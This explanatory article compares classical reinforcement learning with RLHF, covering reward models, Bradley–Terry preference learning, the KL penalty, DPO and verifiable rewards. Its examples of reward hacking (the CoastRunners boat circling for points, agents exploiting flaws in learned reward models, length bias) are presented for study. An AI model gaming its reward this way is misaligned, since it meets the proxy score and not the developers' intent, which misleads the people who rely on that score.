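# What "reward model" and "RL environment" mean in language model training

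## Agent, environment and reward in classical reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error, using numerical scores that follow its choices. Researchers developed it on board games, video games and robots. Developers of large language models now use it too, after first training the model to predict text. The two groups often use the same terms to mean different things. A "reward model" may be an estimate of a reward that the world already gives, a learned stand-in for human preference, or a scorer of individual steps in a chain of reasoning. Some writers also use the term for a program that checks answers. An "RL environment" may be everything outside the learning program, or a package of tasks, tools and graders that a company sells to an AI lab.

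The newer usages are easiest to understand by comparison with the older one, which most researchers learn from the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018).

### The decision process

The textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside the agent. They interact in discrete time steps. At step t, the agent receives a representation of the environment's situation, called the state Sₜ, and selects an action Aₜ. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward Rₜ₊₁, and is in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The move from one state to the next is called a transition. The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. If these probabilities depend only on the current state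 and action, the process is a Markov decision process (MDP). The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects the future.

Many authors split p into two functions and write the process as a tuple. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) uses (S, A, T, r, H), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the transition probabilities, r is the reward function, and H is the horizon, the number of steps the agent plans for. Other versions let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, or replace the horizon with a discount rate.

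One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go back and recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery leaves the charge low with probability β. With probability 1 − β, the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Recharging gives a reward of 0 and returns the battery to high.

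A policy, written π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning consists of changing the policy so as to increase the expected return, which is the total of the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, rewards of −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2 give a return of −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, 12.

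The value function v(s) is the average return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy from there. Reward and value are easy to confuse, since both are single numbers that go with a state. For the robot, recharging has a reward of zero but may still be the best choice, because it leads to a state with a higher value. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used both. Its reward, as Sutton and Barto describe it, was determined by the rules of Go: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every other point in the game. A separate neural network, the value network, estimated how good each board position was by predicting this reward.

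### One step of the Gym interface

Most researchers encounter these definitions through software. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) presented a library of tasks, called environments, with a common interface. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the library's maintained successor.

A typical beginner's task is CartPole, in which a pole stands on a cart and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. An episode, meaning one complete attempt, starts with a call to a function named `reset`. It returns a first observation of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The example in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide comes to roughly 0.012, −0.010, 0.023 and 0.015. The agent picks an action, 0 for left or 1 for right, and the program passes it to the environment:

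`observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)`

The simulator applies the push, calculates where the cart and pole are a moment later, and returns five things. The observation holds the four new numbers, and the reward is 1. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, `terminated` becomes true if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart runs more than 2.4 units from the centre, and `truncated` becomes true after 500 steps. The fifth, `info`, holds diagnostic data. The program repeats the call until either flag is true, so the highest possible return is 500.

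Towers and colleagues explain why a learning algorithm needs two flags for the end of an episode. After a fall, no further reward is possible, so the value of the final state is zero. A time limit cuts off an episode that could have continued, so the algorithm should estimate the reward that would have followed.

In MDP notation, `step` draws the next state from T and computes the reward from R in the same call. (Strictly, it returns an observation of the new state, which may be partial; a process with partial observations is called a partially observable MDP.) The mathematics does not require combining the two functions, and the same library has a second, less common interface that keeps them separate. But the combined call is the convention, which libraries as recent as *Jaxnasium* (2026) still follow, so people who learned the subject by writing code have received the reward from an object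 named `env`.

Gym provided an abstraction for the environment but not for the agent, because Brockman and colleagues wanted users to be free to write agents in different styles. In one style they describe, the agent receives only the observation, and the learning algorithm collects the rewards separately and uses them later to update the policy. Language model training normally works this way, with the reward changing the model's parameters but not appearing in the text the model reads.

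### The case for placing the reward in the environment

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto write that the environment "gives rise to rewards" and that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside the agent. This rule draws the boundary inside a robot's casing or an animal's skin, so a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, as do a person's muscles. The machinery that computes the reward also counts as external, even if it sits inside the same body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to rewrite its own task. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward arises and still find the problem hard, much as a person can understand a Rubik's cube completely and fail to solve it. Some researchers place the reward inside the agent instead.

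This framework rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) compares its role in the field to that of the Church–Turing thesis in computing, since researchers presuppose it in their work. The paper also reports an analysis by Bowling and colleagues of when the hypothesis holds. If a goal is a set of preferences over outcomes, a reward function of the usual kind can express it if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for expected utility, and the fifth concerns time. Completeness, one of the four, requires a definite ranking of any two outcomes, so a person who regards happiness and justice as incomparable has a goal that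 no reward function captures. Independence, another of the four, excludes some common attitudes to risk. These restrictions hardly matter for tasks such as CartPole or chess.

The best argument for the classical usage is that it makes results comparable. If the reward belongs to the environment, two research groups with entirely different algorithms face the same problem, and the one whose agent earns the higher return has done better at it. Mathewson (2024) criticises this arrangement in *The Reward Problem*, but grants that an external reward allows a fair comparison of agents, which a reward inside each agent does not. To keep results comparable, Brockman and colleagues promised a new version number whenever an environment's behaviour changed. CartPole, for example, has a limit of 200 steps in version 0 and 500 in version 1, so a return of 200 in one is not the same result as a return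 of 200 in the other.

Within the formalism, the reward cannot be wrong, because the best policy is defined as the one with the highest expected return and there is no other measure to check the reward against. This makes it easier to prove theorems and compare algorithms. It also separates the goal from the method, since whoever supplies the reward need not know the right actions. Sutton and Barto count this as a major advantage over learning from correct examples. A chess program, for example, needs a rule that recognises checkmate, but nobody has to tell it which moves lead there.

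### Rewards that a designer wrote

People still have to write the reward rule, and different rules can define different problems even when the rest of the environment is identical. The Farama Foundation's version of CartPole lets users choose between two reasonable ways to reward keeping the pole up. The default gives 1 for every step. The alternative, turned on with `sutton_barto_reward`, gives −1 for the step on which the episode terminates and 0 for every other step. Under the default, and without discounting, an agent that drops the pole at step 400 earns 400 and one that drops it at step 10 earns 10. Under the alternative, both earn −1, and only a discount rate below 1 makes the later fall preferable.

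Mathewson uses cases like this to argue that rewards in reinforcement learning have always come from people. Even in Go, he notes, the winner of a finished game is not always obvious, so programmers had to pick a scoring rule that a computer could apply. More complex tasks required people to invent more of the reward. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's team combined several signals from the game and weighted them by their own judgment of what mattered. Training was about ten times slower when they rewarded only winning. Sony's team, which trained an agent to race in Gran Turismo, first rewarded progress around the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect the reward without risking a collision, so the team added a reward for overtaking.

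This practice conflicts with the textbook's advice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. But designers add intermediate rewards because a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives the agent very little to learn from. Sutton and Barto concede much of this in a later chapter, where they describe reward design as often an informal search by trial and error and warn that agents can find unexpected and even dangerous ways to obtain reward.

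The best-known case is a boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players of the game CoastRunners are meant to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. The OpenAI team used the score as the reward, assuming that it would match the aim of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

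By the definitions of the decision process, nothing went wrong in that lagoon. The agent maximised its return, and the circling policy was better than one that finished the race. Google DeepMind (2020) gives the same account, in which the points acted as a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to the goal, and changed which policy was optimal. The result is a failure only by a second standard, the race as people understand it, which the tuple does not include. The game's makers, not OpenAI, wrote the scoring rule for human players who already knew that they were in a race, and the mistake was to adopt it as a reward.

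The ground truth is what the designers want, here a boat that finishes first. A proxy is the measurable score that stands in for it. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. It also happens outside machine learning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* lists the boat alongside universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the ratings.

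### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an MDP defines the best behaviour for a given reward function but doesn't specify where that function came from. They call an MDP without its reward function a world model, and they judge a reward function against r*, the true reward function that the designer has in mind. The designer also pictures the world in which the agent will work, and she writes a proxy so that an agent that maximises it in that world will also do well by r*. Classical algorithms use the proxy as the definition of the task, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as evidence about r* only in the situations that the designer had considered.

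Their example is a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. On such maps a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so her choice of proxy cannot tell the robot which of them she meant. The formal assumption is that a designer picks a proxy with probability proportional to

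exp(β × the true reward that the proxy's behaviour earns in the training world).

Here β measures how competent the designer is, and it is unrelated to the soda-can robot's β. Applying Bayes' rule to this assumption gives a probability for each candidate r*, given the proxy. The robot then draws a sample of candidates and plans for the worst of them. Because some candidates penalize lava heavily, the robot goes around it.

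The team tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps had 5 percent lava. A literal robot, which took the proxy at face value, drove across lava when that was the shorter way, while a cautious robot, which reasoned about r*, avoided it. A second version modelled reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, but at test time one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and worked from 50 raw readings per cell. The method still worked when the designer had fitted the proxy directly to those readings, but both robots did clearly worse when she had defined it on the output of a terrain classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake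 at least one lava cell for the target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to match behaviour planned on classified terrain using a reward function linear in the raw readings, and the classifier's labels are not a linear function of those readings.

This is thin evidence that the method would work at scale. The reward functions were linear, the maps were tiny, and the designer was a formula with a simple pattern of error. The authors also concede that a robot which avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. They could count the failures only because they had written r* themselves. Outside such an experiment, nobody has r* as a function that a computer can evaluate; a designer who had it would use it as the reward. Still, the distinction between the written reward and the intended one does not depend on how well the algorithm performs, and it applies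 to any score that a training process maximises.

### A language model as a decision process

To train a language model by reinforcement learning, a developer has to decide what counts as a state and an action. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on a training algorithm for language models, describes the two usual choices, a token-level and a response-level Markov decision process (MDP).

In the token-level version, each action is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The state is the prompt x together with all the tokens so far. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The transition is deterministic, since the new state is the old text with the chosen token added at the end. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the reward as zero at every token except the one that marks the end of the response, where it equals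 R(x, y), the score of the whole response y to the prompt x.

In the response-level version, the whole response is a single action. The developer draws a prompt from a dataset, the model generates a response, the response receives a score, and the episode ends. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where the player's choice of arm does not affect what comes next. The action set is enormous because it contains every possible response, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the bandit view needs neither states nor a transition function.

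| | Token-level | Response-level |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt plus the tokens so far | The prompt only |
| Action | The next token | The complete response |
| Transition | Append the token | None |
| Reward | Zero until the last token, then R(x, y) | R(x, y) |
| Steps in an episode | As many as there are tokens | One |

If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the token-level and response-level versions give every response the same return. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, show that the sum over tokens then reduces to R(x, y). In the token-level version, a half-finished proof is a state with a value, and a designer can attach a reward to each completed step. The response-level version has no such state, so a wrong answer after forty good lines is one action with a low score. The added detail makes the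 token-level state space very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different responses of ten tokens, and hardly any of them will ever occur in training.

A language model that answers a single prompt has a simpler environment than a classical agent. In CartPole, the environment simulates moving bodies, and the agent has to learn how they respond. The language model has no such dynamics to learn, because the next state is whatever it has just written. Its environment consists only of a stock of prompts and the rule that produces R(x, y). In the training Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer also replaces the reward, which the designer of a classical agent must accept as a fixed part of the world, with a learned model of human preferences.

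The transition is deterministic only while the model works alone on its own text. When the model runs a program or queries a search engine during a task, the next state includes output that it did not write and could not fully predict, so the environment again has behaviour for the policy to learn.

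## Reward models as estimates of a given reward and as stand-ins for human preference

In language model training, "reward model" usually means a network that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. In model-based reinforcement learning, it means a network that estimates a reward the environment already gives. Both networks learn from examples to assign a single number to an input. Researchers can check the estimate in model-based reinforcement learning by comparing it with the environment's reward. A preference model usually has no such reward to be compared with, and its output is used as the reward instead.

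### Predicting rewards that the environment gives

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns an approximation of its environment and uses it to try out actions without taking them. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such agent, PlaNet, which controls simulated robots from camera images. From recorded episodes, PlaNet learns a transition model, which predicts the next state, and a reward model, which predicts the reward in a given state. To choose an action, PlaNet samples many candidate sequences of actions, runs each through the transition model, and adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts. It then samples new candidates close to the best ones. After several rounds, it takes the first action of the resulting plan, receives a new image, and plans again from scratch.

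Each time PlaNet acts, a call to `env.step` returns the actual reward, and the program stores it with the image and the action. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the squared difference between the predicted reward and the recorded one:

(r̂ₜ − rₜ)²

If a reward model predicts 0.8 and the environment returns 0.5, the prediction is 0.3 too high, and no human judgment is needed to establish that. *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction* (2019) uses only this kind of error to train the agent's entire model of its environment. That model learns to predict the environment's rewards several steps ahead, with no separate loss term for predicting images or states.

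Dreamer, PlaNet's successor, learns a policy inside the model instead of searching for a plan at every step. In *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the agent repeatedly learns the model from past experience, improves its policy on imagined episodes with predicted rewards, and acts in the real environment to collect more data. A value model estimates the total imagined reward still to come. Averaged over 20 control tasks, Dreamer scored 823 after five million environment steps, against 332 for PlaNet. These scores are rewards from the real environment, so an agent that had only learned to exploit flaws in its reward model would have scored badly.

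Such flaws matter because a planner looks for actions with a high predicted reward, and some predictions are high because they are wrong. The PlaNet paper warns that a transition model with no randomness makes it easy for the planner to exploit inaccuracies. But when PlaNet carries out a bad plan, the environment returns the true reward, which goes into the next round of training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone, without this correction. Even then, the game determines whether the agent has obtained a diamond.

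Later papers on Dreamer, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), call this component a reward predictor, which is a clearer name.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) removes the reward from the environment. The agent still receives observations and sends actions, but it learns about the goal only from a person who watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, the person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them.

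Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts and learns to increase the reward that a neural network predicts. The program picks pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to the person to compare. The network learns from all the comparisons so far, which changes the rewards that the policy is trained to increase. Using the network saves human time, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could practically score.

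Most of the experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" hid a task's existing reward function from the agent and used it to grade the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, it did slightly better than an agent trained on the true reward. The paper suggests that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent failed to beat the first level of Qbert. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's own reward, because labelers favoured any progress towards passing other cars.

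The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, so the team showed the result in videos instead of reporting a score. The network's error could therefore be measured on the paper's tasks with a known reward, but not on this one. Christiano and colleagues call the network both a "reward predictor" and a "reward model", so the name alone doesn't show whether it estimates a given reward or stands in for human preference.

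### The Bradley–Terry loss

To train a preference reward model, a developer has to turn statements such as "this one is better" into numbers. The usual method is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of a labeler preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

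Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives

P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

The developer then looks for the scores that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

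loss = −average of log σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w is the score of the response that the labeler preferred and r_l is the score of the other one.

Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a labeler will prefer the first with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. If the labeler prefers the first, the loss on this comparison is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeler prefers the other response, the loss is about 1.31, and training narrows the gap.

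| Scores | Gap | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 6.2 and 5.2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2.4 and 0.4 | 2 | 0.88 |

Adding 5 to both responses' scores doesn't change the predicted preference, so the score has no natural zero. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for an answer to a tax question therefore don't show that the poem is the better response, because labelers only compared responses to the same prompt. Doubling both scores does change the prediction, because the size of the gap reflects how consistently labelers choose one response over the other.

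Developers therefore set a zero by convention. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), which describes the training of a Chinese chatbot, adds a term to the loss that pulls scores towards zero, because they had fluctuated widely during training. The choice of zero does not affect which policy is best when each episode has exactly one reward, but it can in a classical environment. If a developer adds 1 to every reward in CartPole's alternative scheme (0 for each step, −1 for the fall), an agent that used to earn the same total no matter when it fell now earns more by staying up longer.

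### From summaries to InstructGPT

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. It points out that when human judgment defines a task, developers can learn about the reward only by asking people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) then used the method on a larger scale to summarise Reddit posts. Its stated ground-truth task was to produce summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that were as good as possible in the researchers' own judgment. The researchers could not make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired labelers to stand in for them, and the reward model stood in for the labelers. In a check on part of the data, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

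The reward model began as a copy of the summarising language model, with a new final layer that outputs one score for a whole summary. The team released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries. After training the reward model, they shifted its scores so that summaries written by Reddit users averaged zero. They used this reward to train a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

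*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the recipe from summaries to many kinds of instructions, producing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked 4 to 9 of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gives between 6 and 36 comparisons for the Bradley–Terry loss. The last stage trained the policy on 31,000 further prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score its responses. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

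Ouyang and colleagues describe the last stage in the terms of classical reinforcement learning. Their policy acts in a "bandit environment" that presents a random prompt, receives a response, returns a reward "determined by the reward model" and ends the episode. The reward model is therefore part of the environment and has the same role as the rule about the pole in CartPole. To the learning algorithm, the reward is a number from outside in both cases.

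However, Lambert says that replacing the fixed reward function with a reward model gives the developer more flexibility and more control over the result, but makes the system harder to build. InstructGPT's developers could collect comparisons of the newest policy's outputs, train a new reward model on them and resume training the policy. In Gym, changing the reward like this would mean giving the environment a new version number. Lambert also defines a reward model loosely, as a learned model of human preferences "or any other classification model", which includes scorers that were not trained on preferences.

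The two senses differ most in how anyone can tell that the model is wrong. The full version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model predicted its own labelers' choices 72.4 percent of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. The remaining 27.6 percent is not all the network's error, because no predictor can match two people who choose differently. If labelers split in the same proportion on every pair, a perfect predictor of the majority would be right about 84 percent of the time. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, it would be right only about 73 percent of the time, and InstructGPT's reward model would already be close to perfect. The agreement rate alone does not distinguish these cases. PlaNet's developers do not face this problem, because the environment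 returns one reward for each step.

### The KL penalty

A policy that only maximised the reward model's score would drift towards whatever text scores highest, however strange. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that the policy started as. In the version for whole responses, the full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

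where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, and β is a weight that the developer chooses. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain response, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

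Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on a single type of answer, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters only because the reward is a learned estimate, whereas a rule such as CartPole's gives the correct reward in every state the cart can reach.

The penalty also changes what counts as the best policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a known result:

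π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, equally likely at the start, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2. With β = 1, the best policy gives the first response 73 percent of the time, which is also how often the Bradley–Terry model expects labelers to prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Without any penalty, the policy would always give the first response, even if its lead were a thousandth of a point.

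The full reward R does not fit the classical definition, in which the reward in a Markov decision process depends on the state and the action. R also depends on how probable the action was under the current policy, so the same response to the same prompt can receive a lower reward later in training. Because the penalty depends on the policy, it cannot be part of the environment, although the reward model's score can be.

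### Implicit reward models

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is practically impossible to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model ignores any constant that two responses to a prompt share. It therefore cancels, and the loss becomes

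−average of log σ(β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

A developer can minimise this directly on the labelers' comparisons, without a separate reward network and without having the policy generate responses during training. The method is called direct preference optimization (DPO), and the quantity β log(π/π_ref) is its implicit reward. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat conventional RLHF on summaries and short dialogues.

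The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, broadens the term again. An implicit reward model is calculated from two language models rather than trained as a separate component. A developer can still use it to score new responses, but *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) cautions that the quality of those scores depends on how well the language model generates text. DPO also still uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that one set of scores explains every labeler's choices.

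### Goals that people can recognise but not program

Learning a reward from people is useful for tasks that are easy to judge but hard to specify. Anyone can see whether a robot has done a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula for one in terms of joint angles and velocities, and harder still to demonstrate one on a robot with a single leg. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as everyday examples. Most of what people ask of a chatbot is also like this. In Lambert's *Lecture 8*, students have to choose between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different language model. Few of the many people who could make this choice could write a program to make it for them.

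Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. On the robotics tasks, a network trained to predict comparisons also worked much better than one trained to predict total rewards, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.

Stiennon and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that a learned reward, even with known faults, can track human preference better than a programmed score. They compared their reward models for summarisation with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. On summaries from models trained only by imitation, ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57 percent of the time. On summaries from policies trained with human feedback, it matched them about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models matched them 62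 percent of the time. When the team selected summaries for a high ROUGE score, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected for a high reward model score.

That comparison is between learned rewards and one rather crude formula. It supports using learned rewards where the alternative is a poor proxy, but it doesn't apply to tasks such as chess, where a program can check exactly whether the goal has been reached.

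### What the scores take for granted

The Bradley–Terry model assigns each response one score, regardless of who is judging. Suppose that 60 percent of labelers always prefer a short answer and 40 percent always prefer a long one. The loss is lowest when the short answer's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model would learn the same gap if every labeler chose the short answer 60 percent of the time. The scores therefore can't distinguish disagreement between groups from inconsistency in individual labelers, and a policy trained on them with a weak KL penalty will produce the answer the majority prefers nearly every time.

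This was a practical concern for InstructGPT, since most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor. To test whether preferences carried over between labelers, Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 percent on the labelers used in training and 69.6 percent on the held-out group, so these labelers had a good deal in common. But they were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, hired through the same two companies and working from the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment with a particular group of labelers, the researchers who instructed them, and the customers who supplied the prompts, rather than with human values. They add that the average labeler may be the wrong judge of a text that concerns a minority.

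Even labelers who agree with one another can prefer something other than what the designers want. In the robotics tasks, the original rewards penalised large torques, the turning forces in the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that term because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. A reward learned from labelers' choices is unlikely to include a penalty for something they can't see. Length causes the opposite problem because it is easy to see. *ChatGLM-RLHF* reports that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured responses, and that a reward model can learn this tendency at the expense of content. Its developers balanced their training data by length to reduce the effect. A reward model can also favor length more than people do. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues'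 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time.

InstructGPT's labeling instructions created a gap of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". They also suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much because the instructions told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. In both cases, the reward model may have learned the labelers' choices quite accurately. More comparisons of the same kind would have improved its predictions of those choices without closing the gap.

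A reward model's scores must also be accurate on text that the labelers never saw, since the policy's output changes as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting feedback early in training on the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. Stiennon and colleagues found that when a policy was optimised too far against a reward model, the scores eventually ran opposite to what people preferred. But the same 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on Reddit posts, agreed with labelers about summaries of news articles 66.5 percent of the time, nearly as often as the labelers agreed with each other (66.9 percent). The change of topic therefore did little harm, and the greater danger is text that a policy has learned to produce because it scores well.

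Fresh data is the remedy in both PlaNet and RLHF, but it is harder to get in RLHF. PlaNet gets a true reward with every step it takes, whereas in RLHF people have to read and judge the text that a new policy produces. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. Judging a long technical answer takes more time than judging a two-second clip of a game, and requires someone who can tell whether the answer is right.

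### Preference reward models in current training

Developers still use these models, but in one of several training stages. In the Tülu 3 recipe, which Lambert describes as a fully open example, the model first learns to imitate about one million examples, then trains on about one million preference pairs. Last comes a short run of reinforcement learning on around 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. The preference stage improves the model's conversation the most.

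With reasoning models, most of the reinforcement learning shifted to problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model with the best-documented recipe, has a long training stage on such problems. Its last stage combines them with reward models for general preferences, which refine the model before release. The reward models cover qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear.

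Training recipes changed again in 2026. For models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek-V4, developers train around ten or more specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to reproduce what the specialists do, so a coding specialist and a conversation specialist can have different rewards. Lambert notes that labs disagree about whether to adopt this approach, and that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. It is therefore not publicly known how much the training of the newest versions of ChatGPT and Claude relied on preference reward models.

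## Verifiers and the claim to do without a reward model

When a task has a known right answer, a developer can check the model's answers with an ordinary program and use the result as the reward. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and describes it as the usual RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. Developers usually call the checking program a verifier, but some call it a reward model, and "verifier" has also meant a trained network.

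### From a prompt to a reward

The verification function returns a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lambert and colleagues set the number to 10 and, as in RLHF, subtract a KL penalty from the function's output. Most later work uses 1 instead of 10.

Many of their prompts come from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the policy has to work out how many each person eats. It writes several solutions, each with a few lines of arithmetic. A program takes the last number in each solution as the final answer and returns 1 if it matches the reference answer, 6, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful solutions more probable.

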